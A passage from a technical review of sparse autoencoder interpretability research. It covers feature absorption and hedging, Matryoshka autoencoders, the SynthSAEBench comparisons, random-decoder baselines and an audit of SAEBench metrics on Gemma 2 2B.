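In the proof, decoder direction 2 can grow longer than 1, which exaggerates how much absorption reduces total activation. With unit-length directions, latent 2 would have to fire at √(1 + δ²), so on inputs with both features the total activation would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. It would still fall continuously as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds. The number of active latents, however, stays at 2 until δ reaches 1 and then drops to 1, so an L0 penalty or a fixed budget favors only complete absorption.

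In the four-feature toy model described earlier, absorption appeared when one of the 5% features (the specific feature) occurred only together with the 25% feature (the general feature). The general feature's latent still had the correct decoder direction, but its encoder row had a negative component along the specific feature's direction, which kept the latent off whenever the specific feature was present. The specific feature's latent had both features in its decoder direction. The latents for the two unrelated features were unaffected.

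Absorption was only partial when the general feature's strength varied. The table shows three inputs that contained both features, with the specific feature always at strength 1.

| Strength of general feature | Specific latent | General latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0 |

If a latent with a unit-length direction fires at 1.27 and contributes 1 unit of the specific feature, it also contributes about 0.78 of the general one. The general latent adds whatever is missing (0.22 in the first row and 0.12 in the second) and stays off when nothing is missing. Its activation is therefore a poor measure of how strong the general feature is on these inputs.

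The effect does not require a strict hierarchy. In another run, the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1. When the specific feature appeared alone, its latent fired at 0.95, and by the same arithmetic it added about 0.3 of the absent general feature.

Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. This test used 12 features and allowed an average of k = 2 active latents per input. The stated frequencies imply an average of 2.14 active features per input, so k was slightly too small, and absorption freed a place for another latent. We therefore don't know whether BatchTopK would absorb if k were large enough to cover every active feature, though few autoencoders trained on language models are likely to have a k that large.

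### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

Looking for absorption in a language model requires a general feature with known labels and many specific features below it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and co-workers chose the first letter of a token. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by more examples and a final word whose first letter the model had to give. They recorded the activation vector at that final word and trained a linear probe, a simple supervised classifier, to read the first letter from it. Most of the autoencoders came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2. Chanin's team used those with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

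For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was closest to the probe's direction. Usually one or two latents stood out. None of the autoencoders performed as well as the probe, and the kind of error they made depended on L0. At low L0, the letter latents seldom fired on a wrong word but missed many right ones, while at high L0 they caught most of the right words but also fired on many wrong ones. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated a much higher value for the same model, about 200. But the best L0 in the letter experiment differed between letters, and the researchers who ran it warn against inferring an optimal L0 from its results.

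Latent 6510 in layer 3 shows where some of the misses come from. It looks like a "starts with S" latent and works reasonably well as one, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 accounts for both false positives and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

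To test whether the model uses this part of latent 1085, the researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other 25. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered the gap by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "starts with S" component of a latent that people would label "short".

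### How often absorption happens

The absorption rate counts such cases automatically. For each letter, the method first finds the main latents. There can be several, because a wide autoencoder may have one latent for uppercase L and another for lowercase l, which is called feature splitting and does little harm as long as each half is recognizable. A further latent counts as a main one if adding it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. The method then collects the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. A word counts as absorbed if one other latent meets two conditions:

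- its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025
- removing it lowers the model's score for the correct letter by at least 1.0 more than removing any other latent

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe gets right.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and co-workers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including L1 autoencoders they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK autoencoders they trained on Llama. In the Gemma autoencoders, the absorption rate rose with width and fell with L0. It varied widely between letters and followed no clear pattern across layers. The measure stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has already copied the first letter to the position of its answer, so removing a latent at the original word no longer affects the answer.

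The measured rate is probably too low, because it misses words that two latents absorb together and words on which the main latent still fires weakly, as in partial absorption. But when a letter's main latent fails to fire on a word, absorption is not always the cause. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the measurement on ReLU and TopK autoencoders and also found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. However, it found that ReLU autoencoders with an L0 below about 50 had no letter latents at all. The latents that best matched a letter covered only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

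Width also affected attempts to change the model's answer. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's real first letter and set the latent for another letter to its usual strength. The model gave the new letter more often when the autoencoder had 16,000 latents than when it had 65,000. Even in the best layers, the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

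### Small dictionaries inside a large one

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but also fewer latents for specific concepts. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train narrow and wide dictionaries together. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls and adapted it from Matryoshka representation learning, a method for training embeddings that remain useful when cut short. According to an earlier post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Noa Nabeshima had been working on the same design independently and had chosen the same name.

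The latents have a fixed order, and training sets several cut-off points m in that order. The reconstruction at each cut-off uses only the first m latents:

x̂ₘ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

loss = sum over all cut-offs m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

An L1 version adds a sparsity penalty at each level, while the BatchTopK version needs none. The levels of a two-level autoencoder share latents and activations, so each inner latent has to be useful both with and without the outer ones.

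Suppose the inner level contains only latent 1, the outer level contains latents 1 and 2, and the features are "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short", an ordinary autoencoder reconstructs both features perfectly with or without absorption, and absorption lowers its L1 penalty by 0.59λ. In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the inner level has to reconstruct the word with latent 1 alone. Its squared error is 1 if latent 1 fires, because it misses only "short", and 2 if latent 1 doesn't fire, as happens with absorption, because it misses both features. Counting the L1 penalty at both levels, absorption lowers the penalty by 1.59λ but raises the squared error by 1, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above 0.63.

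With BatchTopK, the autoencoder selects its active latents once from the whole dictionary, and each level uses whichever of them it contains. The inner levels therefore have no limit of their own on how many latents can be active. In one autoencoder with 36,864 latents, about 32 were active per token, and 22 of those were among the first 2,304, where the general latents are.

### Absorption, probing and reconstruction

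Bussmann and colleagues first trained an L1 Matryoshka autoencoder on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary autoencoder's parent latents switched off when their children were active, but the Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents stayed on. Its decoder directions also matched the true features, except for small components of other features. Training adjusted its penalty to reach the true L0 of about 1.23, which helped, but the true L0 is unknown for a language model.

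The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for Lily and Sue, but its latent for female names still fired on both.

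The main test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents, with cut-offs at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. It compared the Matryoshka design with six others, including TopK, Gated and JumpReLU, on SAEBench. The table gives the results for an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

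Absorption fell by about 90%, and reconstruction became slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues expected the worse reconstruction, since absorption lets an autoencoder reconstruct more with the same number of active latents. At higher L0, the Matryoshka reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions about as well as the BatchTopK reconstructions did.

Matryoshka autoencoders also did better than BatchTopK at every L0 on sparse probing, which here meant classifying texts by profession, sentiment, language, code or news topic from a single latent. They had the best scores of all the designs on two SAEBench tests that switch latents off:

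- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)* starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every nurse is a woman. Switching off the latents for gender should make the classifier better at recognizing the profession.
- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)* uses a separate classifier for each class. Switching off the latents for one class should harm that classifier and leave the others alone.

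The Matryoshka latents also had less in common with one another. A second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions, explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions but only 42% in Matryoshka's, which suggests that fewer Matryoshka latents represent combinations of features. Matryoshka's scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell. Training took about 50% longer. On the chess-playing model used in earlier comparisons, Matryoshka autoencoders had no clear advantage and did slightly worse than the others at an L0 above about 150.

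The first-letter test suits this design particularly well. First letters are among the most common features of a token, so their latents belong in the innermost level, while latents for single words come much later. The nested losses discourage absorption only if a cut-off separates the parent latent from the child. More than half of the 65,536 latents lie beyond the fourth cut-off, and nothing in the loss stops one latent in that group from absorbing another. A rare parent such as "dog breed" could be in that group with its children. This would explain why a version with ten levels had slightly less absorption than the one with five, though it also did more damage to the language model's predictions. Choosing the cut-offs at random during training would eventually separate any pair, but this did no better than fixed cut-offs on the benchmarks.

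Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but nothing in their design ensures that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out.

### Why the inner levels hedge

An inner level has to reconstruct the whole activation vector with a small part of the dictionary, which produces hedging. The innermost level in the Gemma experiment had 2,048 latents, and Chanin and colleagues had measured the most hedging in autoencoders with 4,096 or fewer. They argue that Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging.

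In the two-level example, suppose "starts with S" appears without "short" on 20% of inputs and with it on 5%, as in the earlier one-latent experiment. If latent 1 represents only "starts with S", the average error is 0.050 at the inner level and zero at the outer level. If latent 1 also contains 0.12 of "short", the inner error falls to 0.041 and the outer error rises to 0.003, for a total of 0.044. The correct dictionary again has a higher loss than one with a mixed latent, even before adding a sparsity term.

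The mixing is half as strong as in an autoencoder with only one latent, where the best direction contained 0.24 of the child, because the outer level limits it. When "short" is present, latent 2 can correct the outer reconstruction, but when "short" is absent, the unwanted component adds to the error at both levels. Bussmann and colleagues tested a variant that removes this limit by preventing the outer levels from influencing the inner ones. At low L0, the variant had less absorption than the standard version but did worse on sparse probing and SCR. More hedging could explain both results, though they did not measure hedging.

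Absorption and hedging change a parent latent in different ways. The table, based on a comparison by Chanin and colleagues, shows these changes for a parent feature and a child feature that appears only when the parent does.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity penalty or budget | reconstruction error |
| Latents available | one for each feature | one for the parent only |
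| Parent latent's encoder | negative component of the child | positive component of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | correct | positive component of the child |
| Child latent's decoder | contains the parent | – |
| In a wider dictionary | worse | better |

In the paper's notation the child implies the parent, though one figure caption reverses the arrow. The paper also says that absorption requires a hierarchy, while hedging requires only correlation. But the toy run in which 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent suggests that a near-hierarchy is enough for absorption.

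### Giving each level a weight

Because absorption and hedging change the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, Chanin and colleagues reasoned that the right mixture of the two might cancel out. They multiplied the loss at each level by a weight βₘ:

loss = sum over all cut-offs m of βₘ · (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ · S(z₁, …, zₘ))

This is the standard Matryoshka loss when every weight is 1, and the loss of an ordinary autoencoder when every weight except the outermost is 0.

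One experiment used a parent feature present on 25% of inputs and three child features, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The autoencoder had four latents, only one of which was in the inner level. Training started from the correct dictionary, so any errors came from the loss. When only the inner loss acted on the parent latent, its encoder gained positive components of all three children. When the inner loss had a weight of 0, the encoder gained negative components instead. At an inner weight of β = 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the dictionary was almost correct.

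The cancellation applies only to the encoder. Nothing offsets hedging in the parent latent's decoder, although a smaller weight does reduce it. For a single child, an outer weight of 1 and a small L1 coefficient λ, a rough calculation gives

child component in the encoder ≈ h − λ/(2β)

where h is the child component in the decoder. The encoder is correct when the two terms are equal, and h is then still slightly above zero. The right β also depends on λ, so the value of 0.25 would not carry over to an autoencoder with a different penalty.

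Chanin and colleagues then trained BatchTopK versions on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents and five levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The outermost level had a weight of 1, and each inner level's weight was a fixed multiple of the weight of the next level out. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from the inside out are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. They trained ten autoencoders from different random starting points for each multiplier.

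A Matryoshka autoencoder with a multiplier of about 0.75 did better than both the ordinary autoencoder and the standard Matryoshka one on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting, and its absorption rate was still low. The probing tests included a new one for parts of speech, such as plural nouns and pronouns. These are general concepts that ought to have latents in the innermost level, where absorption and hedging should affect them most.

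SCR scores were the exception and improved at higher multipliers. SCR and TPP are both supposed to measure how well latents isolate a concept, and the researchers could not fully explain why the two metrics gave different results. Bussmann and colleagues had seen something similar. Giving the outermost level more weight than the others preserved the language model's predictions better but led to worse results on SCR and absorption.

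None of these scores measures hedging directly. If the standard version hedges too much, we would expect the improvement at 0.75, but a smaller weight on the inner levels also constrains the outer ones less, which could raise the scores by itself. Measuring the hedging degree at each multiplier would help separate the two explanations. Chanin's audit of SAEBench also found variation between runs, which is another reason for caution, though ten runs per setting is more than most comparisons have.

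### Why one weight does not suit every child

In the toy model with β = 0.25, all three children were equally common. Chanin and colleagues then made the children appear on 2%, 20% and 50% of the inputs with the parent. With the best single weight they found, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly with the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still absorbed the parent slightly.

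The approximate formula explains the pattern. Its hedging term, h, grows with the child's frequency, because a common child accounts for more of the inner level's error. The absorption term, λ/(2β), does not depend on frequency. When the child is rarer, absorption lowers the penalty on fewer inputs, but the inactive parent latent also harms the inner reconstruction on fewer inputs, so the two effects cancel. A common child therefore needs a smaller weight than a rare one, but each level has a single weight that applies to every child of every latent in that level.

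In a language model, "starts with S" has thousands of children, from very common words to very rare ones, so any single weight will be too high for some and too low for others. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. That would let "starts with S" and "noun" have different weights, but all the children of "starts with S" would still share one. Their toy result implies that each pair of parent and child needs its own weight, and they leave finding a practical way to do this to future work.

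## Comparing the variants where the true features are known

Papers that propose a new autoencoder usually test it on their own synthetic data, often with only a few dozen features. This is enough to isolate one distortion, but it makes results from different papers hard to compare. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released SynthSAEBench so that researchers could test every design on the same, much larger data. They used it to compare L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and the newer Matching Pursuit autoencoders.

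### Data and measures

With 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, the feature directions have to overlap. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a language model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

Of these features, 10,880 form 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below each root. Siblings are never active together, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The generator also adds weak correlations among all the features. The most common feature has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. On average, 34 features are active per input, mostly with strengths around 4 or 5.

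Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents and trained on 200 million samples. L0 ranged from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionaries too narrow, so some hedging is built into the test.

Besides explained variance, they used two main measures. *Matched similarity* (the paper's "mean correlation coefficient") pairs each latent with a different true feature to give the highest total cosine similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. It ignores sign. *F1* treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its decoder direction. If a feature is present on 100 inputs and its latent fires on 120, including 90 of those 100, then precision is 0.75, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.82.

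Matched similarity depends only on the decoder, while F1 depends mainly on when the encoder makes a latent fire, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. For example, a "dog" latent whose decoder direction includes part of "golden retriever" could still fire on every dog and nothing else. Its F1 would be perfect, but the mixed direction would lower its matched similarity.

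### The ranking

Matryoshka autoencoders had the best matched similarity and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the data poorly. Matching Pursuit had the highest explained variance but scored poorly on matched similarity and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK fell in between, with nearly equal results. Ranking the designs by reconstruction would therefore have put the one with the worst latents first, as can also happen when L0 is too low.

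The data may favour the Matryoshka design. The 128 tree roots are also the 128 most common features, and the innermost level of the Matryoshka autoencoders had 128 latents. Matryoshka also led when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, but there were still 128 roots. They also gave the Matryoshka autoencoders an improved auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, but many latents still almost never fired at the lowest L0, where the scores fell.

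Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activation vectors, did much better than any autoencoder, reaching an average F1 of 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. A simple linear method can therefore extract information that the autoencoders miss. But the comparison favours the probes, because each probe had its own firing threshold, tuned for F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

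### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

An ordinary encoder computes all its activations in one step. Matching Pursuit, which Costa and colleagues adapted for sparse autoencoders in 2025, has no separate encoder and selects latents one at a time:

1. Start with the whole activation vector as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Find the decoder direction with the largest projection onto the residual.
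3. Add that projection to the latent's activation and subtract its contribution from the residual.
4. Repeat until there have been k selections.

Matching Pursuit selects latents one at a time, taking account of what the earlier ones explained. If two latents overlap, a one-step encoder can count their shared part twice, while Matching Pursuit subtracts that part when it selects the first latent. O'Neill and colleagues had proved that one-step encoders cannot always find the best activations, so a stepwise method looked like a natural improvement.

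However, stepwise selection can also favour mixed latents. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and are both present with strength 1. With a correct dictionary, the first step assigns 1.6 to one feature and the second assigns 0.64 to the other, leaving a squared error of 0.23. The input's projection onto a latent halfway between the features is 1.79, so the procedure selects that latent first and reconstructs the input exactly in one step. At a cosine similarity of 0.15, the correct dictionary's error would be only 0.02, but the procedure would still select the mixed latent first.

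To test the effect of overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 25 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap raised the explained variance of Matching Pursuit, even though its matched similarity and F1 fell, and lowered the explained variance of every other design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit fits accidental overlaps instead of learning the features, and that this may be why simple encoders are hard to beat.

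This is much easier in a small space. By a rough calculation, if the residual points in a random direction, the best of 4,096 random decoder directions removes about 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Later selections reduce the residual further, even if none of the chosen directions matches a feature.

Part of the problem may be the fixed number of selections. On an input with 15 features, a Matching Pursuit autoencoder with k = 25 still makes 25 selections. TopK also makes a fixed number of selections but encodes in one step, so including it in the comparison would have helped separate the effect of the fixed number from the effect of Matching Pursuit's multi-step encoder.

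### Correlation and variable strength

Stronger correlation between features raised the explained variance of every design except Matryoshka, where dead latents seem to have interfered. It slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on matched similarity. These results fit the account of hedging.

The effect was small, but the correlations were also weak. At the default setting, the published formulas give two features a typical underlying correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. The strongest setting raises this only to about 0.08, because the generator scales down any set of correlations that would be mathematically impossible. The five-feature model that showed mixing at low L0 used a correlation of 0.4. The trees create much stronger correlations, but the trees were present at every setting, so this test provides little evidence of how much damage strong correlation does.

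Changing how much feature strengths varied had a larger effect. As their standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 10, matched similarity improved and F1 fell for every design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that occasional strong activations make a feature's direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to tell from overlap with other features. Some of the fall in F1 may come from the scoring. The generator replaces negative strengths with zero, so at a standard deviation of 10, about a third of the features that count as present have zero strength, and no detector could find them.

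At the highest spreads, plain L1 autoencoders had the best matched similarity of all the designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cannot explain this. Matched similarity ignores activation size, so it does not penalize L1 for shrinkage, but that is also true at low spreads, where L1 did not lead. L1, the oldest design, may sometimes be the best choice for someone who needs only the directions.

### Random baselines

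Korznikov and colleagues also published their study in February 2026. In their synthetic test, described earlier, three of the four designs recovered at most 9% of the true features. The researchers then asked whether the usual tests on language models would reveal a failure like this. They trained three restricted versions of each autoencoder:

- *Frozen decoder*: the decoder directions are random and never change.
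- *Soft-frozen decoder*: each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

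| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained autoencoder on every test, so the claim that random baselines perform comparably depends on taking the best version for each test. Across two language models, with 30 comparisons per test, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on causal editing. But some of the margins are very small. On probing with one latent, where guessing would score 0.50, the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance.

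The soft-frozen version can still learn directions fairly close to true features, although Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have almost no chance of reaching any particular one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature, and fully trained autoencoders on SynthSAEBench averaged only 0.56 to 0.79. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of at most about 0.31 to a true feature, yet the causal editing score still fell only to 0.68. This result is stronger evidence that the editing test does not require accurate feature directions.

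### Why 9% and 0.88 do not conflict

A recovery rate of at most 9% seems to contradict an F1 of 0.88, but the two figures measure different things on different data.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True features and dimensions | 16,384 in 768 | 3,200 in 100 |
| Active features per dimension | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Similarity to nearest neighbour | 0.15 | about 0.35 |
| Latents per true feature | 0.25 | 1 |
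| Relations between features | trees and weak correlations | none |
| Score | average F1 over latents | share of features matched |

A perfect dictionary of 4,096 latents would have an F1 of 1 on SynthSAEBench but recover only a quarter of the features. Korznikov and colleagues also included far rarer features. About half of theirs appear on less than 0.05% of inputs, the base frequency of the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. Their test is harder because the features are more crowded and rarer, but easier because the features have no hierarchy and the SAE has a latent for each one.

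They also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. They measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka comes last here, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked it first for latent quality. Their measure, matched similarity, allows each feature only one latent, while the measure used here has no such limit. The dictionaries may also differ in width. With 4,096 latents, an average over all 16,384 features could not get far above 0.5, so TopK's 0.83 must come from either a wider dictionary or an average over latents.

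Training may also have differed. At k = 20, TopK explained 90% of the variance and BatchTopK 80%, although BatchTopK had reconstructed better than TopK on both language models that Bussmann and colleagues tested. A training problem in the BatchTopK runs could produce this reversal. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success on their synthetic data as an artefact of the simple setup, because restricted versions of TopK remained competitive on Gemma. The disagreement makes the ranking below TopK uncertain, and the first comparison did not include TopK.

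### Which language model tests track true quality

In May 2026, Chanin used SynthSAEBench to audit three SAEBench tests: sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). He ran synthetic versions of them on 35 autoencoders, covering five designs and seven L0 values. A useful test should give higher scores to autoencoders with higher matched similarity, so the table shows the rank correlation between the two, with the number of latents each test used in brackets. The last two columns repeat the tests on rare features outside the 4,096 most frequent, where a high correlation would be a warning sign.

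| Test | Few latents | Many latents | Rare features, few | Rare features, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.70 (1) | 0.49 (16) | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 (10) | 0.60 (500) | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 (10) | −0.64 (500) | – | – |

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well. TPP did not track it at the usual setting of 10 latents. With either 10 or 500 latents, TPP tracked quality better through features the autoencoders were not expected to learn than through those they were. SCR looked useful at 10 latents, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better autoencoders tended to get worse SCR scores. Another problem with TPP and SCR is that their 500-latent scores on Gemma 2 2B fell as training went on.

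Chanin recommends against using TPP or SCR. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, which had the best scores on both. It also weakens the evidence for weighting the Matryoshka levels, since TPP was one of the tests that favoured a multiplier of 0.75. The sparse probing results still support both the Matryoshka design and the weighting. Chanin did not audit the absorption rate, which he treats as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a measure of overall quality.

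Sparse probing can miss errors in the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a published Gemma autoencoder, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction, and the autoencoder's sparse probing score did not change. Its automated interpretability score did not change either. In that test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when it fires. Both scores depend only on when latents fire, so these tests would miss a badly hedged decoder. TPP, SCR and causal editing all detected the shuffling.

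A randomized autoencoder with the same L0 still scored 0.74 on probing with five latents, compared with 0.86 for the original. This helps reconcile the audit with the random baselines. Probing can rank trained autoencoders in roughly the right order even though a high score does not prove that an autoencoder has learned the right features.

The most dependable test was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of five. Repeated runs on the same autoencoder varied by only about 0.2%. But even this test was poor at separating similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores showed a difference between variants that he could confidently distinguish from chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction. He could not check causal editing or automated interpretability against true features, because those tests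 need a real language model or real text.

### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results carry over to language models because the benchmark reproduces patterns already seen there. These include Matryoshka's good latents despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit's poor latents despite good reconstruction, and the gap between autoencoders and supervised probes. This gives their argument some support, but they knew the patterns in advance, so reproducing them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Some of the earlier evidence for Matryoshka also came from TPP and SCR.

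Every feature in the benchmark is a direction, so nonlinear features cannot explain the imperfect scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso infer that the autoencoders and their training limit the scores. This inference holds for the synthetic data, but in a language model nonlinear features could cause further errors and affect some designs more than others. A design that fits the benchmark's accidental overlaps might also behave differently where overlap carries information, as Prieto and colleagues found it can in small networks.

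The choice of width also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso want designs that find clean features even when the dictionary is too narrow, so they treat the hedging caused by a narrow dictionary as the problem to solve. But the ratio of one latent to four features is a guess, and they kept 4,096 latents when they varied the data. A design that performs best at this width may not do so with more latents, when absorption matters more than hedging.

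Even the audit's results changed when Chanin repeated it on variants of the benchmark, training five autoencoders on each. SCR with 10 latents had a rank correlation of 0.90 with matched similarity when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features appeared 1.5 times as often. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only five autoencoders, but they show that relying on one set of synthetic features is risky.

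Optimizing for the benchmark carries the same risk. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude worked largely unsupervised to improve autoencoders on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.95, partly by turning an algorithm from a 2010 paper into an encoder. The author warns that the improvements have not yet been verified on language models. In the comments, he suspected that many of the high scores came from over-optimizing for this one synthetic model, and he planned to build a set of synthetic models with different properties. The decoder directions were still far from the true features, and he doubted that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents could reach a matched similarity above 0.87 without a new kind of reconstruction loss.
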